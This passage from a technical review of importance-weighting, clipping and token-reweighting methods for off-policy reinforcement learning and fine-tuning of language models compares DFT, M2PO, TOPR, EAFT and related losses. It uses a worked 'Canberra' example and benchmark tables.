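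Let $\pi$ be the current policy and $\mu$ the sampler, meaning whichever policy wrote the data. On-policy training follows the average of $A(y)\,\nabla \ln \pi(y)$ over the policy's own answers $y$. Multiplying and dividing by $\mu(y)$ turns this into an average over the sampler's answers:

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,A(y)\,\nabla\ln\pi(y) = \sum_y \mu(y)\,\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}\,A(y)\,\nabla\ln\pi(y)$$

As long as the sampler can produce every answer the policy can, the weighted update is unbiased, meaning its average equals the on-policy gradient.

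Suppose the sampler is an expert that gives "Canberra" 0.99 and "Sydney" 0.01, while the policy gives the reverse. Of 100 expert answers, about 99 are "Canberra", each with a weight of 0.01/0.99, or 0.0101. Together they count as one answer, about as many as the policy would produce in 100 samples of its own. If "Canberra" scores 1 and everything else 0, the expected push is 0.0099, and it again takes 108 units to raise the probability of "Canberra" to one half, compared with 5.6 under NLL. Training no longer has to wait for the policy to sample "Canberra" by chance, but the weight shrinks each push from nearly full size to about a hundredth of that.

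### Why long answers are a problem

An answer's ratio is the product of its tokens' ratios, so small differences compound. The weights average 1 over the sampler's answers, but they can vary enormously. Suppose the tokens' ratios are independent and typically differ from 1 by 0.1, which makes the average squared ratio 1.01. The average squared weight is then $1.01^{100}$, or 2.7, for a 100-token answer and about 21,000 for a 1,000-token answer. Dividing the number of answers by the average squared weight gives the effective sample size. For 21,000 of the 1,000-token answers, that is about 1, the same as for a single on-policy answer, because a handful of them carry nearly all the weight. Bai, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Enabling Token-wise Importance Sampling in Off-Policy RLVR with Proximal KL Regularization*, also note that the variance can grow exponentially with length.

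Many trainers therefore weight each token by its own ratio instead of by the product of the ratios across the answer. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) explains that whole-answer and per-token weights are unbiased for different quantities. A per-token weight corrects for the choice of one token, but does not correct for how likely the policy was to reach that point or how it would have continued. *Mathematical Formulations of Rollout Correction Methods in verl* (Li, 2025) gives a bias for per-token weights that grows with the square of the answer's length.

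This bias can be an advantage for corrections. If an expert is nearly certain to write the ten-step solution in which the policy gets each step right with probability 0.4, the whole-answer weight is about 0.0001, while the weight on each separate step is 0.4. The policy trains on the later steps as if it had found the earlier ones itself. Bai and colleagues got better results on math problems with per-token weights than with whole-answer weights or no weights.

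### Capping and masking

Limits on extreme ratios predate their use in language models. *GIPO* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier methods, Retrace (2016) and V-trace (2018), as forerunners. Both estimate how much reward will follow a given step, and both cap the ratios to keep the estimate from varying too much. Retrace multiplies the capped ratios along the answer, so distant rewards count for less. V-trace uses one cap for the ratios in that product and another for the ratio that weights the immediate correction. The second capped ratio also weights the policy update.

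The cap on the immediate correction changes which policy V-trace evaluates. With a cap of $c$, that policy's probabilities are proportional to $\min(c\mu, \pi)$. For the expert and the policy above, with a cap of 1, this minimum is 0.01 for each city, so the evaluated policy gives them equal probability. The cap biases the estimate away from the current policy and toward the sampler, which in this case means toward the right answer.

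**Truncated importance sampling** applies the same idea to each token of a language model's answer. It weights each token by $\min(\rho, C)$, where $\rho$ is the token's importance ratio and $C$ is often 2. With $C = 2$, truncation reduces the weight only of tokens that are more than twice as likely under the current policy as under the sampler. If an older version of the policy generated the data, these tokens include corrections that the policy has begun to learn.

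**IcePop**, as Wang and Zhang (2025) describe it in *From Two Policies to Three*, drops every token whose ratio lies outside a lower and an upper bound. This removes tokens that are much more likely under the sampler than under the policy, including an expert's corrections. The policy then learns only from tokens on which the two models roughly agree, which biases training toward leaving their disagreements unchanged.

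**Whole-answer masks** drop an answer if the product of its ratios exceeds a limit. Li gives the example of a policy whose ratios average 1.1. A 10-token answer then has a product of 2.6 and may stay in the batch, while a 100-token answer has a product of about 13,780 and is dropped, so the policy learns mostly from short answers. Using the geometric mean of the ratios instead avoids this, since it is 1.1 for both answers.

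A stricter version discards a whole answer if even one token's ratio is too low. The developers of INTELLECT-3, a language model, set the threshold at 0.00001. This rule also discards long answers more often than short ones. If one token in 10,000 is below the threshold, the rule discards about 10% of 1,000-token answers and 63% of 10,000-token answers.

The table shows the weight that each rule gives to a correction in two situations:

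| Rule | "Canberra" from the expert (ratio 0.01) | "Canberra" sampled at 0.01 and now at 0.05 (ratio 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact weight | 0.01 | 5 |
| Truncation at 2 | 0.01 | 2 |
| Two-sided mask, 0.5 to 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Whole-answer mask at 2 | 0.01 | 0 |

### When the sampling and training software disagree

Trainers mostly use these rules on the policy's own recent answers, to cope with numerical differences between the sampling and training software. *LongCat-Next* (2026) argues for filtering and reports that one or a few tokens often triggered a collapse. Such a token could have a probability above 0.4 in the sampling software and only 0.01 in the training software, while the other tokens in the same answer differed by about 0.001 on average. Averaging over the answer can hide such a token. In a 10,000-token answer, one token with a ratio of 0.025 lowers the geometric mean only from 1 to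 0.9996.

Dropping such a token does little harm, because its high probability was a numerical error. But an expert that gives the right token a probability of 0.4 when the policy gives it 0.01 produces the same ratio. The ratio measures how much the two probabilities differ but not why, so a mask that suits software noise can delete corrections when trainers apply it to expert data.

*Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracked which tokens each rule affects. Truncating weights at 2 mostly affected tokens to which the sampling software gave a low probability, and IcePop mostly removed tokens with a ratio below 0.5. The paper also tested a cap that tightens as the training software's confidence rises. Of the tokens this cap affected, 83% had a probability of at least 0.9, compared with 25% under ordinary truncation.

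*Deconstructing Off-Policy Ratios* (2026) likewise found that masking concentrates on improbable tokens. As with PPO's clip, this happens because a fixed bound on the ratio lets a small probability change only slightly in absolute terms.

Truncation can also make training less stable, although it is meant to stabilize it. Qi and colleagues compared two methods with and without a cap on the weights, using 1,460 solvable problems. Both capped versions collapsed earlier and did substantially worse. They suspect the cause is the weight lost on rare tokens, but they didn't test this separately. The uncapped versions also collapsed eventually, so the cap wasn't the only cause.

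Truncated weights did well in a shorter test. In *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Zhou and Lan (2026) trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model on Countdown for 40 steps, using sampling software that stored the parameters at low precision. The model reached 26.4% accuracy with no correction, 43.2% with weights capped at 2, and 46.5% with sampling software that matched the training software. The mismatch stayed small and roughly constant throughout, so truncation seems to handle that kind of error well. This result doesn't conflict with a collapse much later in training.

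### Learning from old answers

Staleness is harder to correct because it grows with every update. When Li and colleagues left the sampler unchanged for all 40 steps, accuracy was 20.9% with capped weights and 0.2% with no correction. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the weights worked until step 11, when the effective sample size fell below half of the batch. Training then drifted away from the on-policy result. To remedy this, they copy the current parameters to the sampler whenever the effective sample size falls that low.

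Another danger is that old data stays in use but teaches almost nothing. Lu, Zhang and colleagues call this "utilization collapse". They trained simulated robots with PPO on stored experience, 88% of which came from policies at least 10,000 versions old. In the most extreme 5% of samples, the probabilities had changed by a factor of 4.3 or more, so clipping removed the gradient from many samples. Their method, GIPO, replaces the clip with a smooth factor:

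$$\exp\left(-\frac{(\ln \rho)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The trainer multiplies the ratio by this factor. With $\sigma = 1$, a ratio of 5 gives a weight of 1.4, so a correction that the policy has begun to learn still counts. The expert's "Canberra", with a ratio of 1/100, gets a weight of less than a millionth, because the factor shrinks a ratio of 1/100 as much as a ratio of 100. GIPO learned faster than PPO on the robot tasks, especially with old data, though the learning curves come from single runs.

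The same loss is clearer in language models. Zheng, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *Prosperity Before Collapse*, stored each batch of answers for 256 updates before training on it. GRPO did worse on this data than on fresh answers. When they removed the clip, the model at first learned much better, sometimes as well as with fresh answers, and then collapsed. So the old answers still contained most of the useful information, and clipping was discarding some of it. On a 32-billion-parameter model, GRPO clipped 1.22% of tokens in old data and 0.05% in fresh data. As in other studies of clipping, the clipped tokens tended to have high entropy.

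Their method, M2PO, sets a limit for the whole batch. It considers only tokens that PPO could clip, meaning those whose update would take them further from the old policy. It then removes the tokens with the largest $(\ln \rho)^2$, one at a time, until the average of this quantity is at most 0.04. This cut the share of removed tokens to 0.06%. The scores below are averages over eight mathematics benchmarks:

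| Model | GRPO, fresh answers | GRPO, 256 updates old | M2PO, 256 updates old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Base-4B | 50.7% | 40.1% | 51.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.3% | 45.7% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 51.6% | 47.0% | 52.6% |

Each score comes from the checkpoint that did best on these same benchmarks, so the scores are somewhat too high, but this applies to every method in the table.

Whether M2PO keeps a correction depends on the rest of the batch. If the probability of "Canberra" has risen from 0.01 to 0.05, its $(\ln\rho)^2$ is 2.6, far above the limit for the average. A batch of 100,000 eligible tokens that otherwise average 0.03 can still include nearly 400 such tokens without exceeding the limit. If the batch does exceed it, however, M2PO drops these tokens first. The experiment used only the model's own old answers, so it doesn't show that M2PO can teach a model answers it never gave.

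### Solutions from an expert

Expert solutions can supply such answers, but the ratio requires the expert's probability for every token. Trainers often don't have it, for example when a person wrote the solution. A common shortcut is to set the expert's probability to 1. The weight on each token then equals the policy's own probability, so an unfamiliar token with probability 0.01 gets a hundredth of the weight it would get under NLL. The loss $1 - p$, which some developers choose deliberately for fine-tuning, weights tokens the same way.

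Yan and colleagues (2025) dealt with this in LUFFY, a method that adds expert solutions to the groups of answers in GRPO. Their "policy shaping" replaces the weight $p$ in the training objective with

$$f(p) = \frac{p}{p + 0.1}$$

Differentiating $f$ gives the gate on the NLL push:

$$\frac{0.1\,p}{(p + 0.1)^2}$$

The gate is largest at $p = 0.1$, where it is 0.25. At 0.01 it is 0.083, about eight times the unshaped weight, and at 0.9 it is 0.09, a tenth of the unshaped weight. Shaping therefore shifts weight from steps that are likely under the policy to steps that are unlikely. In the two-answer model, "Canberra" takes 32 units to get from 0.01 to one half, compared with 108 without shaping. But for very small probabilities the gate is still about $10p$, so getting from 0.0001 to one half takes about 1,030 units. That is roughly a tenth of the time it takes without shaping, but a hundred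 times as long as under NLL.

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Where to Look*, instead raise the weight where the policy most underrates the expert. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on problems with images, with one solution from a 32-billion-parameter model in each group of answers. For every expert token they computed the gap

$$\Delta = \ln \mu - \ln \pi$$

and standardised it within the solution to get $\tilde\Delta$. The token's weight is

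$$\frac{\pi}{\mu} \cdot \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\tilde\Delta}}$$

where $\beta$ sets how sharply the weight responds to the gap. They used only expert solutions that reached the correct answer, which makes a large gap more likely to be a correction.

The second factor never exceeds 1, so "Canberra" still gets a weight of at most 0.0101. The method works mainly by lowering the weights of other tokens. With $\beta = 5$, a token with a ratio of 1 and a gap one standard deviation below average gets a weight of 0.0067. This puts the weight of "Canberra" above that of a familiar token, but does little to speed up the correction in absolute terms.

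Average accuracy on five benchmarks was 57.2% with GRPO alone, 57.0% with expert solutions but no extra factor, and 58.5% with the full method. With DAPO, the figures were 56.9%, 57.5% and 59.5%. Adding expert solutions alone did little, as expected if the ratio suppresses their unfamiliar steps. The gains from the extra factor are modest and partly reflect a favourable choice of $\beta$, since Lu and colleagues chose it using the benchmarks they report. With $\beta$ values from 7 to 15, the GRPO version scored between 57.3% and 57.7%.

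### Why penalties need a brake

With off-policy data, trainers can drop the ratio more safely for right answers than for wrong ones. Without a ratio, a reward for "Canberra" pushes its logit up by $1 - p$, as NLL does, and this push shrinks as the policy learns the answer. A penalty without a ratio has the same size but the opposite direction, so it grows as the wrong answer becomes less likely. Suppose an older policy wrote "Sydney" with probability 0.99 and the current policy gives it only 0.01. The penalty still pushes the logit down by 0.99 every time the old answer comes up. The policy has almost nothing left to correct on this question, but each update still changes parameters that it uses elsewhere.

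Multiplying the penalty by the ratio weakens it as the policy's probability for "Sydney" falls. While the policy still gives "Sydney" 0.99, the ratio is 1, so the correction keeps its full strength while it is needed. At a probability of 0.01, the ratio is 0.01/0.99, so the push falls to 0.01. Lowering the probability further, from 0.01 to 0.0001, takes 4.6 units without the ratio and about 9,800 with it.

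Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE (TOPR), which Le Roux and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses this asymmetry. Good answers get a weight of 1 whatever their probability, so "Canberra" gets the full NLL gradient. Bad answers get their importance ratio, capped at 1. This biases training toward the good answers in the data, which helps the policy learn corrections if the grader is right. The policy learns a wrong answer just as quickly if the grader marks it as good.

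Two experiments support limiting penalties. Qi and colleagues prevented collapse by blocking penalties on tokens whose probability had already fallen by 0.5. Li, Zhou and Lan tried a correction for stale data that doesn't multiply by the ratio. After 20 steps with this correction, penalised tokens had typically lost 48% of their probability and rewarded tokens had lost 31%. With ratio weights, the two groups had changed by about the same amount.

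TOPR may shrink its penalty too early on long answers, because it uses the ratio of the whole answer. If the tokens of a 1,000-token answer have each become 1% less likely, the ratio is about 0.00004 and the penalty practically vanishes, even if the policy would still make the same mistake. Shrinking the penalty also didn't keep training stable on very old data. When Zheng and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on answers 256 updates old, TOPR was among several methods that had serious trouble staying stable, though its inventors hadn't designed it for data that old.

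## Fine-tuning losses that discount unlikely tokens

With expert solutions, weighting tokens by the policy's own probability is a side effect of a shortcut. In *On the Generalization of SFT*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) recommend the same weighting for ordinary fine-tuning because they regard plain NLL as a distorted form of reinforcement learning. Their method, Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), takes one line of code.

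### The argument for DFT

Suppose the policy samples an answer $y$, which earns a reward of 1 if it matches the demonstration $y^*$ and 0 otherwise. The NLL update is then equal to

$$\nabla\ln\pi(y^*) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}[y=y^*]}{\pi(y)}\,\nabla\ln\pi(y)\right]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[y=y^*]$ is the reward. This is a policy gradient in which the reward is divided by the policy's probability of the answer, so a less likely demonstration earns a larger reward. Wu and colleagues blame this division for unstable training and overfitting. To cancel it, they multiply the loss by the target's probability $p$, which the trainer treats as a constant when computing the gradient. The gradient becomes $-p\,\nabla\ln p = -\nabla p$, the same as for the loss $1-p$.

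In the running example, the policy samples "Canberra" once in a hundred tries. NLL divides by that probability, 0.01, so the one success counts 100 times as much and the average push is 0.99. DFT removes the factor of 100, which reduces the average push to 0.0099. Diao and colleagues describe this as damping the gradient where the model is "surprised" or wrong.

The algebra is correct, but it shows only that NLL differs from reinforcement learning, not that NLL is faulty. Dividing by $p$ exactly compensates for how rarely the policy would sample the demonstration. This would cause rare, huge updates if trainers sampled from the policy, but fine-tuning uses every demonstration once per pass and pushes its target's logit by $1-p$, which never exceeds 1. One could equally start from NLL and object that reinforcement learning multiplies its updates by $p$. That factor is why reinforcement learning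 struggles to correct a confident error, as Razin and colleagues found.

The argument also doesn't lead to the rule that works. It calls for weighting a demonstration by the probability of the whole answer, which is tiny for long answers. Wu and colleagues therefore weighted each token by its own probability instead. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, they compared the options by average accuracy on five benchmarks:

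| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 15.92% |
| NLL | 18.01% |
| Whole-answer probability as weight | 15.75% |
| Geometric mean of the token probabilities as weight | 17.21% |
| Each token's own probability as weight (DFT) | 31.58% |

The geometric mean gives all tokens in an answer the same weight, and its result is close to NLL's. The gain must therefore come from weighting tokens within an answer differently, which the argument from reinforcement learning doesn't explain.

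### What DFT improves

DFT produced a higher average score than NLL in all five models that Wu and colleagues trained on 100,000 worked mathematics solutions. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score rose from 21.25% to 37.15% with DFT and to 23.62% with NLL. On the AIME 2024 competition, NLL lowered this model's score from 6.68% to 2.48%, while DFT raised it to 8.56%. DFT also beat NLL at all four learning rates they tried on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, so a poor choice of learning rate doesn't explain the gap.

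Part of the gain probably comes from concentrating probability on the most likely tokens. The benchmark answers were sampled at temperature 1, so the model drew each token from its full distribution, including the unlikely tokens. Concentrating probability helps on such a test even if the loss teaches no new mathematics. Wu and colleagues also trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on its own correct answers, where an expert's unfamiliar wording plays no role. The model scored 24.0% after training on this data with NLL and 35.4% with DFT.

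Wang and colleagues, who developed PriFT, repeated the comparison and also measured pass@16, the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DFT raised accuracy per attempt to 35.9%, compared with 23.5% for NLL. But its pass@16 was 53.9%, compared with 55.5% for NLL and 64.1% for the model before fine-tuning. They then trained each fine-tuned model further with reinforcement learning, which has fewer correct answers to reward when a model's outputs are less varied. With Qwen3-8B-Base, the DFT model started 13 points ahead of the NLL model but finished 3 points behind. With a smaller model, DFT stayed ahead.

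Wu and colleagues report one experiment similar to the "Canberra" case. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that people typed into a search engine, NLL raised accuracy from 31.24% to 36.62%, while DFT lowered it to 30.14%. They conclude that DFT "tends to reinforce the model's existing beliefs" and recommend NLL for teaching new facts. The 1.1-point drop is small, so the clearer finding is that DFT did not produce the gain that NLL produced with the same data.

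### TALR, ProFit and PriFT

Other methods use the same signal with different weights:

| Method | Weight on a target with probability $p$ | Source of $p$ | Weight on "Canberra" at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLL | 1 | None | 1 |
| DFT | $p$ | Current model | 0.01 |
| TALR | $p^{1/\tau}$, but at least 0.01 | Current model | 0.01 if $\tau \le 1$, 0.1 if $\tau = 2$ |
| ProFit | 1 above a threshold, otherwise 0 | Current model | 0 with a threshold of 0.1 |
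| PriFT-prob | $p$ | Frozen original model | 0.01 throughout |
| PriFT-mass | 1 or 0, by the target's rank | Frozen original model | 0 throughout |

**TALR** comes from *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which first shows that a smaller learning rate prevents much of the loss of general ability, then adds token weights because that alone isn't enough. In the implementation used by *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the trainer resets $\tau$ at every step to the median of the answers' average losses in the batch. If the median loss is 4, "Canberra" gets a weight of 0.32. If it is 0.5, the rule gives $p^2$, which the floor raises to 0.01. TALR therefore discounts unlikely tokens more heavily on subjects the model predicts well, so it offers little help with an isolated error in one of those subjects.

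The floor does matter for very unlikely targets. With $\tau = 1$, a correct answer takes about 570 units to rise from 0.0001 to one half in the two-answer model, compared with 10,017 under DFT. The floor can also prevent lock-in. With $\tau = 0.5$ and 95% correct labels, training without a floor would drive the probability of "Canberra" from 0.01 toward zero, but with the floor it rises. With only 80% correct labels, it gets stuck at about 0.04 even with the floor.

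In **ProFit**, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) drop tokens whose probability falls below a threshold, arguing that these are mostly replaceable wording. They had Gemini 3 Pro sort the tokens of reference answers into core and trivial ones, and looked up each token's probability under a 4-billion-parameter model. Core tokens clustered at high probabilities, and trivial ones dominated the low range. Some core tokens still have low probabilities, as "Canberra" would. When they raised the threshold, scores on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell slightly, which they attribute to dropping rare names and terms.

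**PriFT** computes its token weights from the original model's probabilities, to avoid the feedback loop that Wang and colleagues observed when weights change during training. PriFT-mass adds up the probabilities of all tokens that are no more likely than the target and keeps the target if the sum is at least 0.5. The most likely token always passes, even if its probability is only 0.05 because there are many good continuations. "Canberra" scores 0.01, so PriFT-mass excludes it for the whole run.

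In the two-answer model, both versions of PriFT should be worse than DFT at learning the "Canberra" correction, because frozen weights make the correction about five times slower and a frozen mask blocks it. Yet PriFT-mass scored 40.7% per attempt on the mathematics benchmarks and 69.6% with 16 attempts, well above DFT on both measures. Average scores on such benchmarks are evidently a poor measure of whether a method can fix a confident error.

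### Results across subjects

In *Beyond Log Likelihood*, Li and colleagues compare NLL with "minus p", which is the same as DFT, in subjects that the models knew to very different degrees. They propose a "capability continuum", on which discounting unlikely tokens helps where pretraining has prepared the model well and hurts where it hasn't. These are some of their results:

| Task and measure | Model | Before training | NLL | "Minus p" |
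|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, average of five benchmarks | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20.23 | 22.67 | 36.51 |
| Code, average of four benchmarks | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 63.6 | 74.7 | 77.8 |
| Medicine, average of ten benchmarks | Llama 3.1 8B | 21.89 | 47.23 | 45.89 |
| Medicine, average of ten benchmarks | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27.55 | 33.56 | 33.83 |
| Seven low-resource languages, average | Qwen2.5-7B | 7.7 | 16.2 | 13.3 |
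| Text puzzles, exact match | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.00 | 35.20 | 0.00 |
| Text puzzles, string similarity | Qwen2.5-7B | 44.92 | 82.48 | 10.15 |

In mathematics, NLL trained only on targets with a probability of at least 0.2 averaged 38.16 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, even better than "minus p". On the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, training on only the most likely 10% of tokens gave the largest improvement, and most of NLL's disadvantage came from the least likely 10%. Training on the unlikely tokens in these worked solutions seems to have hurt more than it helped.

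That isn't true of every subject. Wang and colleagues trained an older model, LLaMA-2-7B, on 10,000 medical exam questions, using either the more likely or the less likely half of the target tokens. When they split the tokens by the current model's probabilities, training on the likely half gave 27.3% accuracy and training on the unlikely half gave 33.8%. Before this training, the model scored 31.4%, so training on the likely half made it worse.

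Li and colleagues also trained general-purpose models to follow instructions and had a grader compare the answers. "Minus p" won 41% of comparisons for the model with 3 billion parameters, about 50% for 7 billion and 57.5% for 14 billion. This fits the continuum, but they also lowered the learning rate from $5 \times 10^{-5}$ to $10^{-6}$ as the models grew, so size wasn't the only difference. The comparison between subjects has a similar weakness, because they sampled the mathematics answers at temperature 1 but always took the most likely token in medicine and on the puzzles. A model that concentrated its probability on fewer tokens therefore had an extra advantage in mathematics.

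### Learning slowly or learning the wrong thing

Each puzzle shows a word in large letters made of keyboard characters, and the model has to read it. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B solved none, but its answers had a similarity of 44.92 to the right words, where 100 is a perfect match. Training with "minus p" lowered the similarity to 10.15, and the other three models also ended far below where they started. Slow learning alone would have left Qwen2.5-7B's similarity near 45 or raised it a little. Wrong labels can't be the cause either, because the program that generates the puzzles supplies the right answers.

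Li and colleagues attribute the drop to "minus p" putting too much weight on likely but unreliable tokens, which reinforces errors. Their measurements on the training data support this. Training with NLL produced a higher average target probability than training with "minus p", even though "minus p" directly maximises that average. Because "minus p" fit the training data worse by this measure, overfitting is ruled out as the explanation.

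In the two-answer model, $1-p$ can't lock in an error when all labels are right, so the damage must involve something that model leaves out, most likely shared parameters. Suppose the network can't yet tell the pictures apart and gives the same probabilities for every puzzle. The labels of different puzzles then compete as if they were conflicting labels for one question. If token $i$ is the right first token in a share $q_i$ of the puzzles, its logit moves at the speed

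$$p_i\Bigl(q_i - \sum_j q_j p_j\Bigr)$$

The factor $p_i$ favours tokens that are already likely, and the model ends up giving one common token nearly all the probability, whatever the picture shows. After that, labels with other tokens barely change the model, so it gets almost no signal for learning to read the pictures. Under NLL the speed is $q_i - p_i$, so the model settles at the true frequencies, which keeps every answer available while it learns to distinguish the pictures. The similarity scores can't confirm this account, but it would explain how correct labels can make a model worse.

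In the low-resource languages, "minus p" improved the average scores of both models tested, but by less than NLL did, which looks like ordinary slower learning. A developer can tell slower learning from harm by checking whether the model scores lower than it did before fine-tuning.

### What the theory leaves out

Li and colleagues prove a theorem that compares how fast each loss reduces errors at the first moment of training. The result matches the two ends of their continuum, with "minus p" faster at the strong end and NLL faster at the weak end.

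The theorem's weak model is uniform, meaning it gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability. For such a model, "minus p" scales every target's push by the same tiny factor, so it is initially equivalent to NLL with a lower learning rate. This predicts slow learning, but not a fall in similarity from 45 to 10. The theorem doesn't cover a model that is confidently wrong, such as one that gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.99 and "Canberra" 0.01. That model is far from uniform, but it isn't strong either, because the strong case requires the probabilities of the true answer and the label to usually add up to at least 0.55. Here they add up to 0.02 when the label is correct, but a wrong label of "Sydney" brings the sum to 1, which meets the requirement.

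The theorem's result for strong models also depends on its assumption of a certain rate of label noise. Without noise, the same formula favours NLL for both strong and weak models. In effect, the proof is about protecting good predictions from bad data, and the model's capability matters because it determines whether there are good predictions to protect.

An experiment in the paper's appendix supports this reading. Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice science test on which it already scored 81%. With the original labels, NLL reached 91.0% and "minus p" 86.2%. After they corrupted some labels, NLL fell to 27.2%, while "minus p" reached 85.0%. They place the clean version at the weak end of the continuum and the noisy version at the strong end, although both use the same model. The corruption changed the labels' accuracy relative to the model's, and disagreements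 are mostly corrections only when the labels are more accurate than the model. The size of NLL's drop is puzzling, however, because they describe the added noise as small, and in the two-answer model a minority of wrong labels doesn't change NLL's most likely answer.

To place a task on the continuum, Li and colleagues measure the average probability that the untrained model gives to the training targets. This average can't be used to tell a strong prior from a mistaken one. A low average may mean that the model spreads its probability over many tokens, or that it gives most of it to a different answer. A high average can hide isolated errors, because most tokens in any answer are easy to predict. Take the target "The capital of Australia is Canberra." If "Canberra" has a probability of 0.01 and the other six tokens (counting the full stop) have 0.95 each, the average is 0.82. That is as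 high as the average for mathematics, so someone following the test would choose "minus p". Li and colleagues acknowledge that the measure can mislead when a model is miscalibrated or confidently hallucinates.

### Replications and adaptive versions

Other groups have confirmed DFT's gains in mathematics for Qwen models, but the results vary elsewhere. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned five models on 2,000 general instructions and averaged their scores on five benchmarks. DFT beat NLL by 8.9 points on Qwen3-4B-Base, mostly because NLL lowered that model's GSM8K score from 82.5% to 55.4%, while DFT raised it to 87.8%. However, DFT averaged less than NLL on Llama 3.1 8B (22.4% against 26.7%) and slightly less on OLMo-2 7B. On GPQA-Diamond, the most knowledge-heavy of the benchmarks, DFT scored below NLL in all five models, by 0.3 to 14.9 points. ProFit matched or beat NLL there in four of the five,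 even though it ignores the least likely tokens. However, it gives full weight to every token above its threshold, whereas DFT also discounts moderately unlikely ones.

Results on code also conflict. Wu et al. and Li et al. both found gains, but Wang et al. did not when they trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on Python problems. The model's average score was 51.8% before training, and it fell to 43.9% with NLL and 42.2% with DFT but rose to 55.3% with PriFT-prob. The model had already been instruction-tuned, so it had more existing ability that new demonstrations could degrade.

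*Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting* (2025) reports that reducing the weight of hard tokens kept Gemma 2 2B from learning the mathematics dataset GSM8K properly, while weighting whole answers worked much better. It suggests that the suppressed tokens were rare in pretraining but essential to the new task. Wu and colleagues found the opposite when they compared token weights with whole-answer weights. The models and weighting formulas differ, so knowing that a task is mathematical is not enough to predict which loss will work.

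*Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) addresses the same problem with FINCH, a method that keeps the token weights unchanged and adjusts the learning rate instead. FINCH lowers the rate for batches with a high average loss and raises it as the model fits the data better. Likelihood still scales the updates, but for the whole batch at once. In a batch of 1,000 tokens, one "Canberra" with a loss of 4.6 raises the average by less than 0.005, so the model learns that correction at nearly the full rate. If most of the batch is unfamiliar, the model learns all of its corrections more slowly.

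*InfoSFT* (2026) still weights tokens, but gives the most weight to targets of intermediate probability. It argues that neither NLL nor DFT balances learning unlikely expert tokens against preserving what the model can already do. The method improved results in mathematics, code and reasoning. However, a target with a probability of 0.01 lies outside the favoured range, so "Canberra" would probably still get a reduced weight.

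*Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* introduces SCALE, which adjusts the fine-tuning update after training instead of discounting tokens during it. The trainer first fine-tunes with plain NLL and freezes the result, then adds small gates that learn how strongly to apply each part of the change. The gates can weaken, reverse or amplify it. SCALE beat DFT on mathematics by 1.9 to 6.1 points in three models, so the full NLL update contained useful changes that discounting would have suppressed. The gates learn by minimising entropy, without using the labels again, so they raise the probability of "Canberra" only if the NLL stage has already made it more likely than "Sydney".

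## Fine-tuning losses that protect confident predictions

DFT gives little weight to every unlikely target, even a harmless synonym where many wordings would do. Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning (EAFT), the method that Diao and colleagues built around confident conflicts, reduces the weight only where the model is confident. Suppose a model gives each of twenty continuations a probability of 0.05 and the training text uses one of them. DFT shrinks the update to a twentieth of its usual size, while EAFT leaves it at full size. On a confident conflict such as "Canberra", the two methods have nearly the same effect, because both give the target little weight.

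EAFT multiplies each token's NLL by the normalised entropy of the model's prediction for that token, which gives "Canberra" a starting weight of about 0.019. In the two-answer model, the probability of "Canberra" takes about 77 units to rise from 0.01 to one half, and about 3,300 units to get there from 0.0001. With DFT, the same increases take 108 and 10,017 units.

In both cases, EAFT delays learning but doesn't change what the model eventually learns. The weight depends on the model's probabilities and not on the label, so right and wrong labels for the same question get the same weight. If 90% of the labels are right, the model still settles at a probability of 0.9 for the right answer, as it does under NLL, but it takes longer to get there.

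This holds only if the trainer treats the weight as a constant when computing the gradient. Li and colleagues note in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* that the published formula leaves that choice open. If the gradient also passes through the weight, the model can reduce its loss by becoming more certain of any answer, because the product of entropy and NLL approaches zero as the model becomes certain of either "Canberra" or "Sydney". In the two-answer model, training then lowers the probability of "Canberra" whenever it starts below about 0.18, even if every label is right.

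### What EAFT preserves

Diao and colleagues trained three models on 19,000 mathematics solutions from a much larger model, all with correct final answers. They tested the models on mathematics and general ability. They measured general ability as the average score on a broad knowledge test (MMLU), an instruction-following test and a Chinese test of what pronouns refer to. FLOW is the method from *Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting* that weights whole answers.

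| Training | Qwen3-4B, maths | Qwen3-4B, general | Qwen2.5-32B, maths | Qwen2.5-32B, general | GLM4-9B, maths | GLM4-9B, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.3 | 81.1 | 43.8 | 84.8 | 34.5 | 76.6 |
| NLL | 69.4 | 76.5 | 66.5 | 81.6 | 40.1 | 70.6 |
| NLL with KL penalty | 69.0 | 79.6 | 53.6 | 80.9 | 36.7 | 70.5 |
| FLOW | 69.2 | 79.1 | 65.4 | 82.4 | 40.4 | 71.4 |
| DFT | 63.5 | 78.1 | 55.3 | 80.7 | 36.4 | 68.2 |
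| EAFT | 69.3 | 80.1 | 65.5 | 83.7 | 39.4 | 72.7 |

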